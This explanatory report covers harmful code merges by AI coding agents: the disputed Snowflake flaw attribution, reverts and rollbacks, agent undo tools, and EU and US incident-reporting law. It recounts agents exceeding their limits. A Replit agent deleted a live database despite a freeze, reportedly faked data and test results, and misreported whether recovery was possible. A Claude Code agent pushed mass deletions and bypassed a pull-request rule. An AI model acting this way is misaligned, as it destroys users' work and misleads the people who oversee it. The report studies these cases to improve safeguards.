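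The best evidence is usually a log of the agent's session that connects an instruction to the edits that followed, if the user or vendor still has one.

### The Snowflake case

In the summer of 2026, a security company publicly blamed an AI tool for a flaw in a public project belonging to Snowflake, a cloud data company, and had to withdraw the claim the same day. On June 18, Snowflake had merged a pull request that updated the automation for copying new GitHub issues into Jira, its internal task tracker. The new version put text from the issue into a command without first making that text safe. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore open an issue that made the automation run other commands and reveal its Jira access token.

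Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira*, reports that his company, Wiz, found the flaw five days later. Wiz's Red Agent, an AI system that looks for security flaws, was scanning Snowflake's public projects under the company's disclosure programme. The agent's first attempt to exploit the flaw failed with an error. The agent analysed the error, changed its approach and obtained the token, which gave read access to Snowflake's internal projects on engineering, security compliance and bug reports.

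Wiz reported the flaw on June 23, and Snowflake restored the earlier, safe code and replaced the token the same day. Snowflake later said its investigation had "found no evidence of unauthorized access", presumably meaning access by anyone other than Wiz, which had used the token to get into Jira. According to Nagli, Snowflake's logs traced all the unusual requests to Wiz's addresses. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* points out that those logs aren't public, so outsiders have to rely on the two companies' word.

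A staged release could not have caught this flaw, because no released version of the software contained the automation file. In a later version of his post, quoted in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, Nagli wrote that GitHub Advanced Security, which includes GitHub's code scanner, had analysed the final pull request without flagging the flaw. GitHub had published a warning about this well-known pattern in July 2025, and zizmor, a free scanner for such automation files, reports it with high confidence. A different scanner would therefore probably have caught the flaw before any outsider did.

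Nagli argues that companies should now expect automated discovery of flaws within hours. The case shows that an AI system can find and exploit a new flaw within days, but not how often this happens, because a company's blog post can't include similar flaws that nobody has found.

#### Who wrote the flaw

Wiz stated in its August 17 account that Copilot Autofix had created the flaw. Its evidence was the merged commit, which listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. Other outlets repeated the claim, including SC Media in *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot*.

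A user of the discussion site Hacker News, vultour, soon pointed out that Snowflake had squashed the pull request and that Copilot appeared on only one of its original commits. Reporters at The Hacker News, a separate publication, found that Copilot's commit had changed a different file. The unsafe edit was in a commit from August 25, 2025, which GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer. Squashing had combined the commits and kept the co-author line, so Copilot seemed to have co-written everything in the pull request. Nagli conceded the point in the Hacker News discussion and corrected his post that evening.

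GitHub rejected Wiz's account after an internal review. Its position and Wiz's two later ones differ as follows.

| Account | Who wrote the unsafe lines | What checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz's update on the evening of August 17 | Unclear whether AI helped | Copilot checked the merged change and passed it |
| Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, in a later statement to ITPro | Not Copilot | GitHub Advanced Security scanned the lines and missed the flaw |
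| GitHub, as reported by The Next Web | A human | Copilot Autofix did not review them |

Snowflake's quoted comments deal with its response to the report and leave the question of authorship alone.

Wiz's evening update contradicts GitHub's account of the review, but Luttwak's later statement is compatible with it. The Next Web's conclusion that Wiz and GitHub could not both be right therefore applies only to the update. A scanner examines code and raises alerts, and Copilot Autofix, according to GitHub, writes repairs for those alerts. The scanner could have read the automation file without raising an alert about the flaw, leaving Autofix with nothing to repair there. Luttwak blurred this distinction by saying that Copilot itself had scanned the lines through GitHub Advanced Security. GitHub has not published the logs that could settle the matter.

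The companies also disagree less about authorship than the headlines suggested. Both now accept that Copilot did not write the unsafe lines, but GitHub also says that a human did. GitHub can presumably check its records of what Copilot produced, but those would not show whether the engineer used another company's assistant. A commit under a person's name is weak evidence that no AI was involved, so Wiz's "unclear" is a fair description.

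Among the original commits, vultour found the one that added the unsafe code but none that removed the safe code it replaced, even though the removal appears in the merged result. Someone may have removed the safe code while resolving conflicts between the old branch and the newer main code, and a person reading commit by commit could easily miss such an edit.

#### What a co-author line proves

In the Snowflake case, the co-author line correctly showed that Copilot had contributed to the pull request. It could not show which file Copilot had changed, whether Copilot had reviewed the rest, or who had decided to accept its suggestion. On an unsquashed commit, the line ties the contribution to that commit, but not to particular lines of code. It is reliable only if the person or tool that wrote the commit message recorded the contribution accurately. A missing co-author line proves even less,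 because users can switch such lines off. Luttwak himself told ITPro that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough".

A team that wants a firmer answer about whether an agent wrote the faulty code has to search the original commits for the one that introduced it and ask that commit's author what tools they used. The team can then check the author's answer against session logs. For Snowflake, the public evidence shows that the June merge was harmful, because it exposed the company to a loss, but does not show that a coding agent wrote the harmful part.

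The same weakness affects statistics that rely on co-author lines. SC Media also reports that GitGuardian, a security company, found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys, at about twice the baseline rate. This is a reason for users to check such commits carefully, but the figure may include secrets that people added to the same commits, and it leaves out Claude Code's work for users who had turned off the co-author line.

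Corrections also spread more slowly than the original claim. The Register, a technology news site, changed its headline from an AI breaking the code to an AI failing to detect the flaw. GitHub also disputes that Copilot Autofix failed to detect it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development keeps a public database of AI incidents, and its entry on the case, *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), presents that failure as fact. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from that database without checking the commits will record a Copilot failure that GitHub denies and that Wiz no longer describes in the same way.

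## Reverting a change, and what a revert cannot undo

Once a team knows which merge caused the harm, the obvious response is to revert it, which undoes the merge's edits to the code. A revert doesn't restore data the change altered in the database, recall emails already sent to customers, or update copies of the software on other people's machines. It may also break newer code that depends on the edits it removes.

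### What a revert does to a project's history

To revert an ordinary commit, Git compares it with the version just before it to find which lines changed. It then makes the opposite edits to the current code and records the result as a new commit, leaving the faulty commit in the history. If other work has since changed the same lines, Git stops until a programmer decides what those lines should be. Git's manual strongly recommends explaining the reason for the revert in the commit message, because the automatic message only names the reverted commit.

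On GitHub, the Revert button on a merged pull request opens a new pull request that reverses the original edits, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains. The main code does not change until someone merges it, so a revert may have to wait for the same checks and approvals as any other change. If the reversed edits conflict with later work, the programmer may have to revert the original commits one by one.

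*How to revert a faulty merge* (Torvalds and Hamano, 2008), written by Git's creator and its maintainer, warns that reverting a merge can cause trouble later. Suppose an agent makes two commits on a branch, and the team merges the branch, discovers a fault and reverts the merge. The agent adds a third commit to the same branch to repair the fault, and the team merges again. The second merge brings in only the third commit's edits, because Git's history still lists the first two commits as merged, even though the revert removed their changes. The agent's own tests may all pass, because its branch contains all three commits.

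If a team reverts a merge and later merges the repaired branch again, the reverted changes stay out unless the team first reverts the revert or has the agent redo the work as new commits. A squashed pull request avoids this problem because it enters the main branch as one ordinary commit. Torvalds advised teams to find the bad commit inside a merge and fix or revert only that one, if possible. Reverting the whole merge also makes later faults harder to trace, since a binary search may end at a single commit that reverses weeks of work.

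### Other ways to undo a change

A team has four alternatives to a revert, and it often needs more than one of them.

| Action | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | The main code, and the live software after the next release | Stored data |
| Rolling back a release | The version in service, which becomes the previous one | The main code, so the next release can bring the fault back |
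| Switching off a feature | Whether customers can reach the faulty code | The faulty code itself, and any data it has altered |
| Restoring a backup | Stored data, which returns to an earlier moment | The code that damaged the data |
| Forward fix | The faulty part of the code | The rest of the change, and the damage already done |

Rolling back a release is usually quicker than a revert because the earlier version already exists and nobody has to merge anything. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* that Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases after they failed their checks. Stripe has not said how many of those rollbacks were false alarms.

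Switching off a feature can be faster still, but only if someone built the switch beforehand, because adding one during an emergency requires a new release.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's database has a table of orders with a column called "tax_rate". On Monday the team merges and releases an agent's change that adds a function, "tax_for", to calculate the tax on an order. The change includes a migration, a script that alters the database when the team releases the code. The migration adds a column called "tax_code", fills it in for existing orders, and deletes "tax_rate". But "tax_for" charges Norwegian customers 30% instead of 25%.

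On Tuesday a colleague's change makes the invoice page use "tax_for". On Wednesday another change adds an accountant's report that reads "tax_code". On Thursday a customer in Oslo complains.

If the team simply reverts Monday's change, Git may report no conflict, because the later changes are in different files. But the invoice page now calls a function that no longer exists. The revert also brings back the old checkout code, which needs the "tax_rate" column, and deletes the migration script from the project. Deleting the script does not reverse what it did to the live database, which still has no "tax_rate" column, so the shop can no longer take any orders.

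The automated tests may hide this. If they build a fresh database from the scripts left in the project, that database has the old column but not the new one. The checkout then passes its tests even though it fails in service. The tests also fail on the accountant's report, which works in service.

A safer sequence is:

1. Pause Norwegian orders to stop the overcharging, and copy the orders table.
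2. Run a new migration that adds "tax_rate" again and keeps "tax_code". For orders from before Monday, take the rates from a backup loaded into a separate database. For newer orders, calculate them from "tax_code".
3. Revert Wednesday's report, then Tuesday's invoice change, then Monday's code. Keep Monday's migration script, because the live database has already run it and the new migration builds on the result.
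4. Release the three reverts together, then fill in "tax_rate" for any orders that arrived after step 2.
5. Delete "tax_code" once nothing uses it.

The team reverts the database first because the old code needs its column as soon as it returns to service. The team then reverts the code changes from newest to oldest, so that no version calls something already removed.

Some database migration tools let a programmer write a reverse script alongside each migration. Reverting the code doesn't run that script, and a script that recreates a deleted column can't recover the values that were in it.

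After all this work, the shop has lost its new invoice page and its report, and the Norwegian customers have still paid too much. A forward fix would change 30 to 25 in one line and keep everything else, but the shop would owe the same refunds.

Monday's change would have been easier to revert if the agent had added the new column, kept the old one, and continued filling in both. paddo recommends this approach for database changes in general, with the old version removed only after both have worked for a while.

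### Choosing between a revert and a forward fix

A revert is a better choice than a forward fix when the change is recent, nothing depends on it and it did not alter stored data. It is especially useful when nobody understands the fault yet, because the team can return to code that worked without diagnosing the new code. A forward fix requires a correct diagnosis, often in a hurry, and can introduce a fault of its own. But a revert discards any good parts of the change along with the bad. If the same pull request had closed a security hole, reverting it would reopen the hole.

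Reverts get harder as code ages, sometimes within months. In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) tried to reverse old merged pull requests against one fixed, recent version of several software projects. In Koog, a JetBrains project, Git could cleanly reverse only 25 of the 119 changes they ended up using, compared with 56 of 100 in Kotest and 65 of 131 in Ktor. In a fourth project, Tracy, a renaming had altered all 213 production files within three months, and almost none of the old changes could be reversed as they stood. The changes they used also had to meet other conditions, such as breaking a test when reversed, so these shares don't estimate how often an ordinary revert works.

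If the change is still causing harm, the team can roll back the release or switch the feature off, and then take its time choosing a repair. This helps less after a database change, because the previous release may fail on the new table just as the reverted checkout did.

### What no revert recovers

If an agent commits a password or key, a revert removes it from the current code but leaves it readable in the earlier commit. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises cancelling or replacing the password or key before doing anything else. That may be enough, since nobody can use it once it is cancelled. The team should also check whether anyone used it while it still worked.

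A team can rewrite the history so that the password never appears in it, but this is laborious and unreliable. Copies survive in colleagues' clones, in forks (other people's copies of the project on GitHub) and in GitHub's cached pages. A colleague with an old clone can put the password back with an ordinary pull and push. Rewriting also changes the identifiers of later commits, strips their signatures and breaks the display of old pull requests. The team needs these records to establish who wrote a change, so if it is still investigating, it should first save a protected copy of the original history.

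The usual remedy for altered or deleted data is a backup, but restoring a full backup also erases everything people have saved since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on small files that an agent's tool had edited. When someone else had since edited another paragraph, restoring the saved file erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the saved text with the current text removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

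Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database. An agent's tool created a table, someone added a row, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the two states would have counted the recovery as perfect. Loading the backup separately and copying across only the damaged records, as in the tax example, is safer.

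The backup also has to survive the accident. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor sent a single command to a hosting provider and deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The provider kept the backups on the same storage volume, so they disappeared too. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) reports an outage of about 30 hours, during which staff rebuilt records from payment histories and confirmation emails. The company eventually recovered a backup that was months old. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Neither loss came from a merge, but a merged migration that deletes a table would leave a team with the same problem.

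If the shop publishes part of its code as a package, reverting the source doesn't change the copies in other people's programs. The shop has to publish a corrected version, mark the bad one as withdrawn and tell the people who use it. If the bad version could steal keys, those users need to replace their keys as well as update. A company also can't pull an installed version of a mobile app back from its customers' phones, so paddo suggests shipping risky mobile features switched off. Caches can also keep old copies of web pages after the source is corrected, until someone clears the caches or the copies expire.

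A team can't unsend an email, and people may have already acted on it. The team can send a correction, and it can refund a payment it should not have taken, but these actions carry their own risks. A bug could refund some customers twice, so it is worth writing and testing a refund script before an emergency. If personal data leaks, the team may not be able to replace it as it would a leaked key, since a customer can't easily change her address.

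### Whether the agent should make the repair

In the data from 2024 and 2025, about 70% of the verified fixes to agent merges were opened by the same product that made the original change. An agent can write a repair in minutes, and its session may still contain the details of the original change. But it may repeat the mistake that caused the fault, or misjudge the damage and what can be recovered.

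#### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the application's live database, even though he had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing without permission. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to July 18 and adds that the agent had reportedly also produced fake data and false test results.

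According to Lemkin's screenshots, quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent ran a command that updates a database's structure after the database appeared to be empty. The agent's messages gave panic as the reason, but the model generated that explanation when Lemkin questioned it, so it is poor evidence of why the model ran the command. Tom's Hardware makes clear that the agent also supplied the usual count of the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

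When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin later tried the rollback anyway, and posted that it "did work", in messages reproduced by LatestLY. The accounts agree that the agent was wrong about recovery but differ on the details. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while heise online mentions a backup that could be imported.

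Replit's documentation correctly stated that a rollback includes database changes and affects the whole development environment, according to The Stack. The deleted data was in the live database, but heise online reports that Replit used the same database for development and live use at the time. This let an agent working on development delete live data, and it is probably also why the rollback could restore it.

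The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested, because the application was a demonstration. But the records were real, and Lemkin said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation. He also pointed out that Replit had backups, which users could restore with one click. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Masad also announced improvements to rollback, separate staging environments for trying changes before release, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

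The agent deleted the data directly rather than through a merge, but a team repairing a merged change may also ask the agent whether a rollback can restore lost data. If Lemkin had believed the agent's answer that it could not, he might have rebuilt by hand the data that a rollback could restore. He told Nolan that he should have challenged the answer. A team can check such an answer by reading the hosting service's documentation and trying the recovery on a copy.

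#### A revert that emptied two projects

In August 2026, a developer wrote on the blog of Karakun, a software company, that an agent had deleted every file in two of his projects while trying to undo a small mistake. He had asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, for a script to tidy a configuration file, but the script had a bug that produced an invalid file. The agent wrote a test that imported the script, and the import also executed it. The script copied two projects, wrote the invalid file into both and pushed the result straight to their main branches.

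The agent noticed that the build was failing and tried to revert in a shallow clone, a copy of a project that in this case contained only the latest commit. With no earlier commit to compare against, Git treated the latest one as having created the entire project, so reverting it deleted everything. The agent had used an option that pauses before committing so that someone can inspect the result, but it committed without inspecting anything and pushed the deletion of 151 files from one project and 723 from the other.

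One of these pushes also started a release of a live website through the hosting company Vercel. The build failed, so Vercel kept the previous version online. The agent then made full clones and restored both projects, with no permanent loss, before telling the developer what had happened. It had not checked whether its pushes had started a release.

Claude Code was in auto mode, but the reviewing model did not stop any of these commands. Importing a script, reverting a commit and pushing are all routine. One command would have listed the deleted files and revealed the problem.

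The developer then tested safeguards by staging an emergency in which a bad commit had broken the live service. Although a written rule required pull requests, the agent pushed its fix straight to the main branch in 2 of 7 runs. Both fixes were correct reverts and did no damage. He then added a script that Git runs before every push to block agent sessions from pushing to the main branch. In six runs with the script, the agent put its fix on a separate branch and waited for approval. In twelve more, it never used an override that would have let it through, even when it knew about the override and the instructions gave it full authority to act. These are small tests by one person, and he notes that an agent could still disable the script. He considers GitHub's branch protection the strongest safeguard, provided that the agent has a separate account without permission to bypass it.

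#### Errors in model-written reverts

Kozyrev and colleagues offer some evidence of how a language model goes wrong when it writes a revert. To improve the instruction files that coding agents read before working on a project, they made practice tasks by removing an old change from a current project and asking an agent to write it again. When Git could not reverse the change and simple steps such as deleting an added file were not enough, a model reconstructed the earlier code.

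In one pool of 280 tasks from Koog, a later check rejected 56, or 20%. In 36 of these, the model had removed an import (a line that makes code from elsewhere available) that the remaining code still needed. In 26, the model had removed the only call to a function but left the function in place. Six tasks had both defects. Of the 56 rejected tasks, 36 had already passed the researchers' automatic test.

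That test accepted a task if removing the change made at least one other test fail, so a program that no longer compiled could pass. A team repairing an incident needs its tests to succeed after the removal. An ordinary build would catch most missing imports, but a leftover function is easier to overlook because the program runs normally without calling it. If the function contained a security flaw, someone could later call it again and bring the flaw back.

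The 20% is therefore not a failure rate for repairs. It may not be the model's failure rate on these tasks either, since the pool probably included changes that Git had reversed without the model. The errors are still a useful warning, because the model undid the visible part of a change and missed code connected to it.

#### Who should decide

It seems reasonable to let an agent draft the repair as long as it can't put the repair into service alone. In the Karakun case, the agent identified the commit to cancel and chose a suitable command, but it was wrong about the copy it was working in. A reviewer who read the list of changed files would have stopped the push without needing to understand the code. Someone should also run any database repair on a copy of the database and check that newer records survive. But if every repair must wait for a person, customers may keep losing money in the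 meantime. Rolling back a tested release, or using a switch the team built earlier, is a better candidate for automatic action than a repair the agent has just invented.

### Undo mechanisms for agents

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to give agents a reliable way to undo their own actions. At each step, it saves the agent's working files and its context, the text the model works from. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier step and restore both, keeping a short summary of the failed attempt to avoid repeating it.

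The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 long engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. In another test, the agent continued each of 50 failed runs both with and without the ability to rewind. It recovered 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

Restoring the context without the files reduced success to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. This is likely because the agent then worked from outdated information about its own files, much as the Karakun agent misjudged its clone. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a related mismatch in agent tools that use Git to undo edits, which restores the files but leaves running programs as they were.

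AgentRewind is more useful before a merge than after one. It restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. The agents in the test also had an automatic checker, which a team facing a live incident lacks. After each attempt, it described the first requirement they had not met.

Waghmare and Sufi propose classifying an agent's actions, before it takes them, by how far they can be undone. They use five classes: no effect, can be restored, can be compensated for, hard to recover from, and irreversible. They labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched.

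Their experiments are more informative than the labels because they show a standard undo command failing in ordinary conditions. In one, an agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. The command was meant to undo the agent's commit, but it moved the branch back by one commit, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's there. A simple check prevented this by blocking the command unless the latest commit was the agent's. The tests used small artificial projects and never had two people writing at the same moment, so a busy project could produce failures that did not appear in the tests.

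Few agent systems seem able to roll anything back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other information between tasks, found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of 435 works. Many of these mechanisms restore the agent's own stored information. The survey found even fewer ways to undo outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion.

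## Who must be told, and how soon

Reverting a harmful merge doesn't change a customer's leaked password or update a program on someone else's computer. The people affected have to do that themselves, and they can't until they learn about the fault. A harmful merge can require four different notices, and no single party knows enough to send them all.

### Four notices and who can send them

The user can report the harmful change to the agent's vendor. If the shop discovers that its agent left a permission check out of the invoice page, the shop has the faulty lines, the pull request and perhaps the session log. The vendor may also have kept a record of the session, but that record doesn't show that the code later caused harm.

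The vendor can warn other users whose code may contain the same fault, because it knows which accounts used a particular model version and when. It usually doesn't know which changes those users merged or whether the faulty lines are still in use. The shop can't send this warning because it doesn't know who the other users are.

The maker of the software can tell its own customers. This is easy for the shop, which has their email addresses. The maker of a free package often has no list of the people who downloaded it, so it has to publish a warning and hope they see it.

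Finally, a company can report to an authority. The company knows only what happened in its own systems, but an authority that receives several similar reports may notice a pattern.

A vendor often can't warn its users about a flaw until one of them reports it. Suppose a model version writes the same flaw into 500 projects, and each team independently has a 1% chance of noticing it in any month. The chance that at least one team notices in the first month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. But any given team has an 89% chance of still not knowing about it after a year. The other teams benefit from an early discovery only if the team that made it tells the vendor and the vendor tells them.

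### Advisories and vulnerability numbers

When many people run the same software, its maker usually warns them by publishing a security advisory that names the product, describes the flaw, and lists the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Many advisories include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Software companies, GitHub and other approved organisations assign the numbers. Automated tools compare the affected versions with the packages a project uses, and alert the team if they find a match.

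This works well for a flaw in a shared package, because everyone has the same code under the same name and can install the same fix, but it works badly for a fault that an agent repeats across private projects. Each project's version of the faulty code has different file and function names and needs its own repair. The catalogue is meant for software that other people can obtain, so the shop's private code would not normally qualify. Separately written programs also generally need separate numbers, even if they contain the same mistake.

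Assigning a CVE number to the agent would not solve this, because updating the agent does not repair the code it has already written.

A warning about a pattern would fit better. It could give the model version, the dates, an example of the faulty code and a rule that scanners can use to find it. GitHub's July 2025 warning about unsafe text in automation files described a pattern in this way, but Snowflake merged that flaw eleven months later, so publishing a pattern doesn't ensure that teams check for it.

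### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain events since September 11, 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. A company that sells an agent-written program under its own name is therefore the program's manufacturer.

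Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without its owner's permission. They must also report severe incidents. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems.

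Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that an unexploited flaw does not by itself require a report. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and help courts interpret it, also exclude flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing from the reporting duty (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). This exclusion would probably have covered the Snowflake flaw that Wiz discovered.

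Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. According to Mondaq, under the European Commission's guidance a manufacturer counts as aware once it is reasonably certain of the event, after a prompt initial assessment.

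The manufacturer files through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which shares the report with national response teams. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act also lets anyone report a flaw or a near miss voluntarily, but the platform does not accept such reports yet.

Manufacturers must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the event and any steps they can take to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but national response teams may inform users themselves if the manufacturer is too slow. The recitals suggest publishing the information on a website, or contacting users directly if the risk justifies it.

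Many web businesses fall outside these rules. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's final guidance, the Act covers software that people install, but not ordinary websites or applications used only in a browser, unless these support a covered product. The shop's website is therefore outside the Act. If the shop also offers a phone app, the Act covers the app and any of the shop's own server software that the app needs to work.

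### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as tools that select job applicants or score people's credit. A coding agent that writes ordinary software would not normally be high-risk, but it could merge a bug into a system that is. If the bug made a hiring tool reject applicants because of their sex, the tool's provider would have to report the incident.

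A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a widespread infringement, which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries.

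Organisations that use a high-risk system must also tell its provider about a serious incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the organisation takes on the provider's reporting duties. Ordinary users of coding agents have no comparable duty to tell the vendor.

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities during its investigation before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates and modified log files among the changes to consider. A team might therefore need to contact the authority before reverting a faulty change to a hiring tool.

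Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 have left it unclear when providers must start reporting under Article 73. The amended text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It does not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026 but probably covers no systems until those rules take effect. After that, providers whose systems use their own general-purpose models will mostly report to the Commission's AI Office rather than to national authorities.

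Article 55 of the EU AI Act also already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The models behind the leading coding agents presumably belong to this group. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments did not postpone the obligations for general-purpose models.

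### Personal data breaches

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a security failure that destroys, loses or alters personal data, or lets someone see it without authorisation. The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, here the shop, must notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These duties apply whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

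The Commission has proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only if the breach is likely to create a high risk, according to Prighter's *Digital Omnibus*. The EU's data-protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026, but Parliament had only a committee draft report by late June, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. The AI Act amendments, also called the "Digital Omnibus", have become law, but the GDPR proposal has not, so the deadline is still 72 hours.

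### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury; a developer loses control of a model, with the same result; or a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

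To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, crime by an AI acting autonomously, or loss of control.

Developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that only large developers have this duty, but Goodwin and a California Assembly analysis apply it to all frontier developers, and they appear to be right.

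New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopts some of California's key definitions but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add detailed rules.

### Three cases

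We assume the shop operates in the EU and sells through a website and a phone app. Its agent is an installed program that uses the vendor's own frontier model.

#### A six-hour checkout failure

If a merged bug prevents customers from paying for six hours but no personal data leaks or disappears, the GDPR is unlikely to require a notice. The AI Act and the two state laws do not apply to the lost sales. Even a six-hour failure of critical infrastructure would meet the AI Act's test for disruption only if the disruption were irreversible.

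The phone app is a harder case, but the shop probably doesn't have to report the bug. The bug made paying, an important function, unavailable, so under a literal reading of the Cyber Resilience Act it could be a severe incident. But the Act's recitals describe severe incidents as ones that affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase users' cybersecurity risk, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates. An ordinary bug does not fit this description well. If the shop is unsure, it can report anyway, because under the Act notification alone does not increase liability.

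#### Exposed customer records

In the second case, a merged change lets strangers read customers' invoices. Suppose an engineer finds the hole on a Friday. At 10 a.m. on Monday, December 7, 2026, the access logs show that an attacker has downloaded thousands of invoices through the app. The shop releases a fix on Wednesday.

If the shop became aware of the attack at 10 a.m. on Monday, its early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act is due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The fuller notification and the GDPR report are both due by 10 a.m. on Thursday. The final report on the vulnerability is due by December 23. The shop must also inform the app's affected users, and the GDPR requires it to tell the customers named in the invoices if the risk to them is high. Releasing the fix on Wednesday does not cancel any of these duties.

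If the attacker had used only the website, the GDPR duties would still apply but the Cyber Resilience Act would not. If the logs showed that nobody had used the hole, the shop would probably have nothing to report under either law. If the logs were missing, the shop could not rule out a breach and would need to assess the risk without them.

In this case, no law requires the shop to tell the agent's vendor, and the vendor has no duty to tell anyone. One shop's leak is probably too small to count as a serious incident under the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The guidance concerns Article 73, but the same definition of a serious incident applies here.

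#### The same flaw in 500 projects

Suppose one model version leaves out the same permission check in 500 projects. Each user must work out its own reporting duties. Those that sell installed software must report under the Cyber Resilience Act if an attacker exploits the flaw in their product. Those that lose personal data must follow the GDPR. A user whose project has the flaw but has not been attacked may have no duty to report, and may not know that the flaw exists.

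The authorities might not connect the reports, because the Act requires the final report on an exploited vulnerability to describe the flaw, its impact and the fix, but not to name the coding agent that wrote the code.

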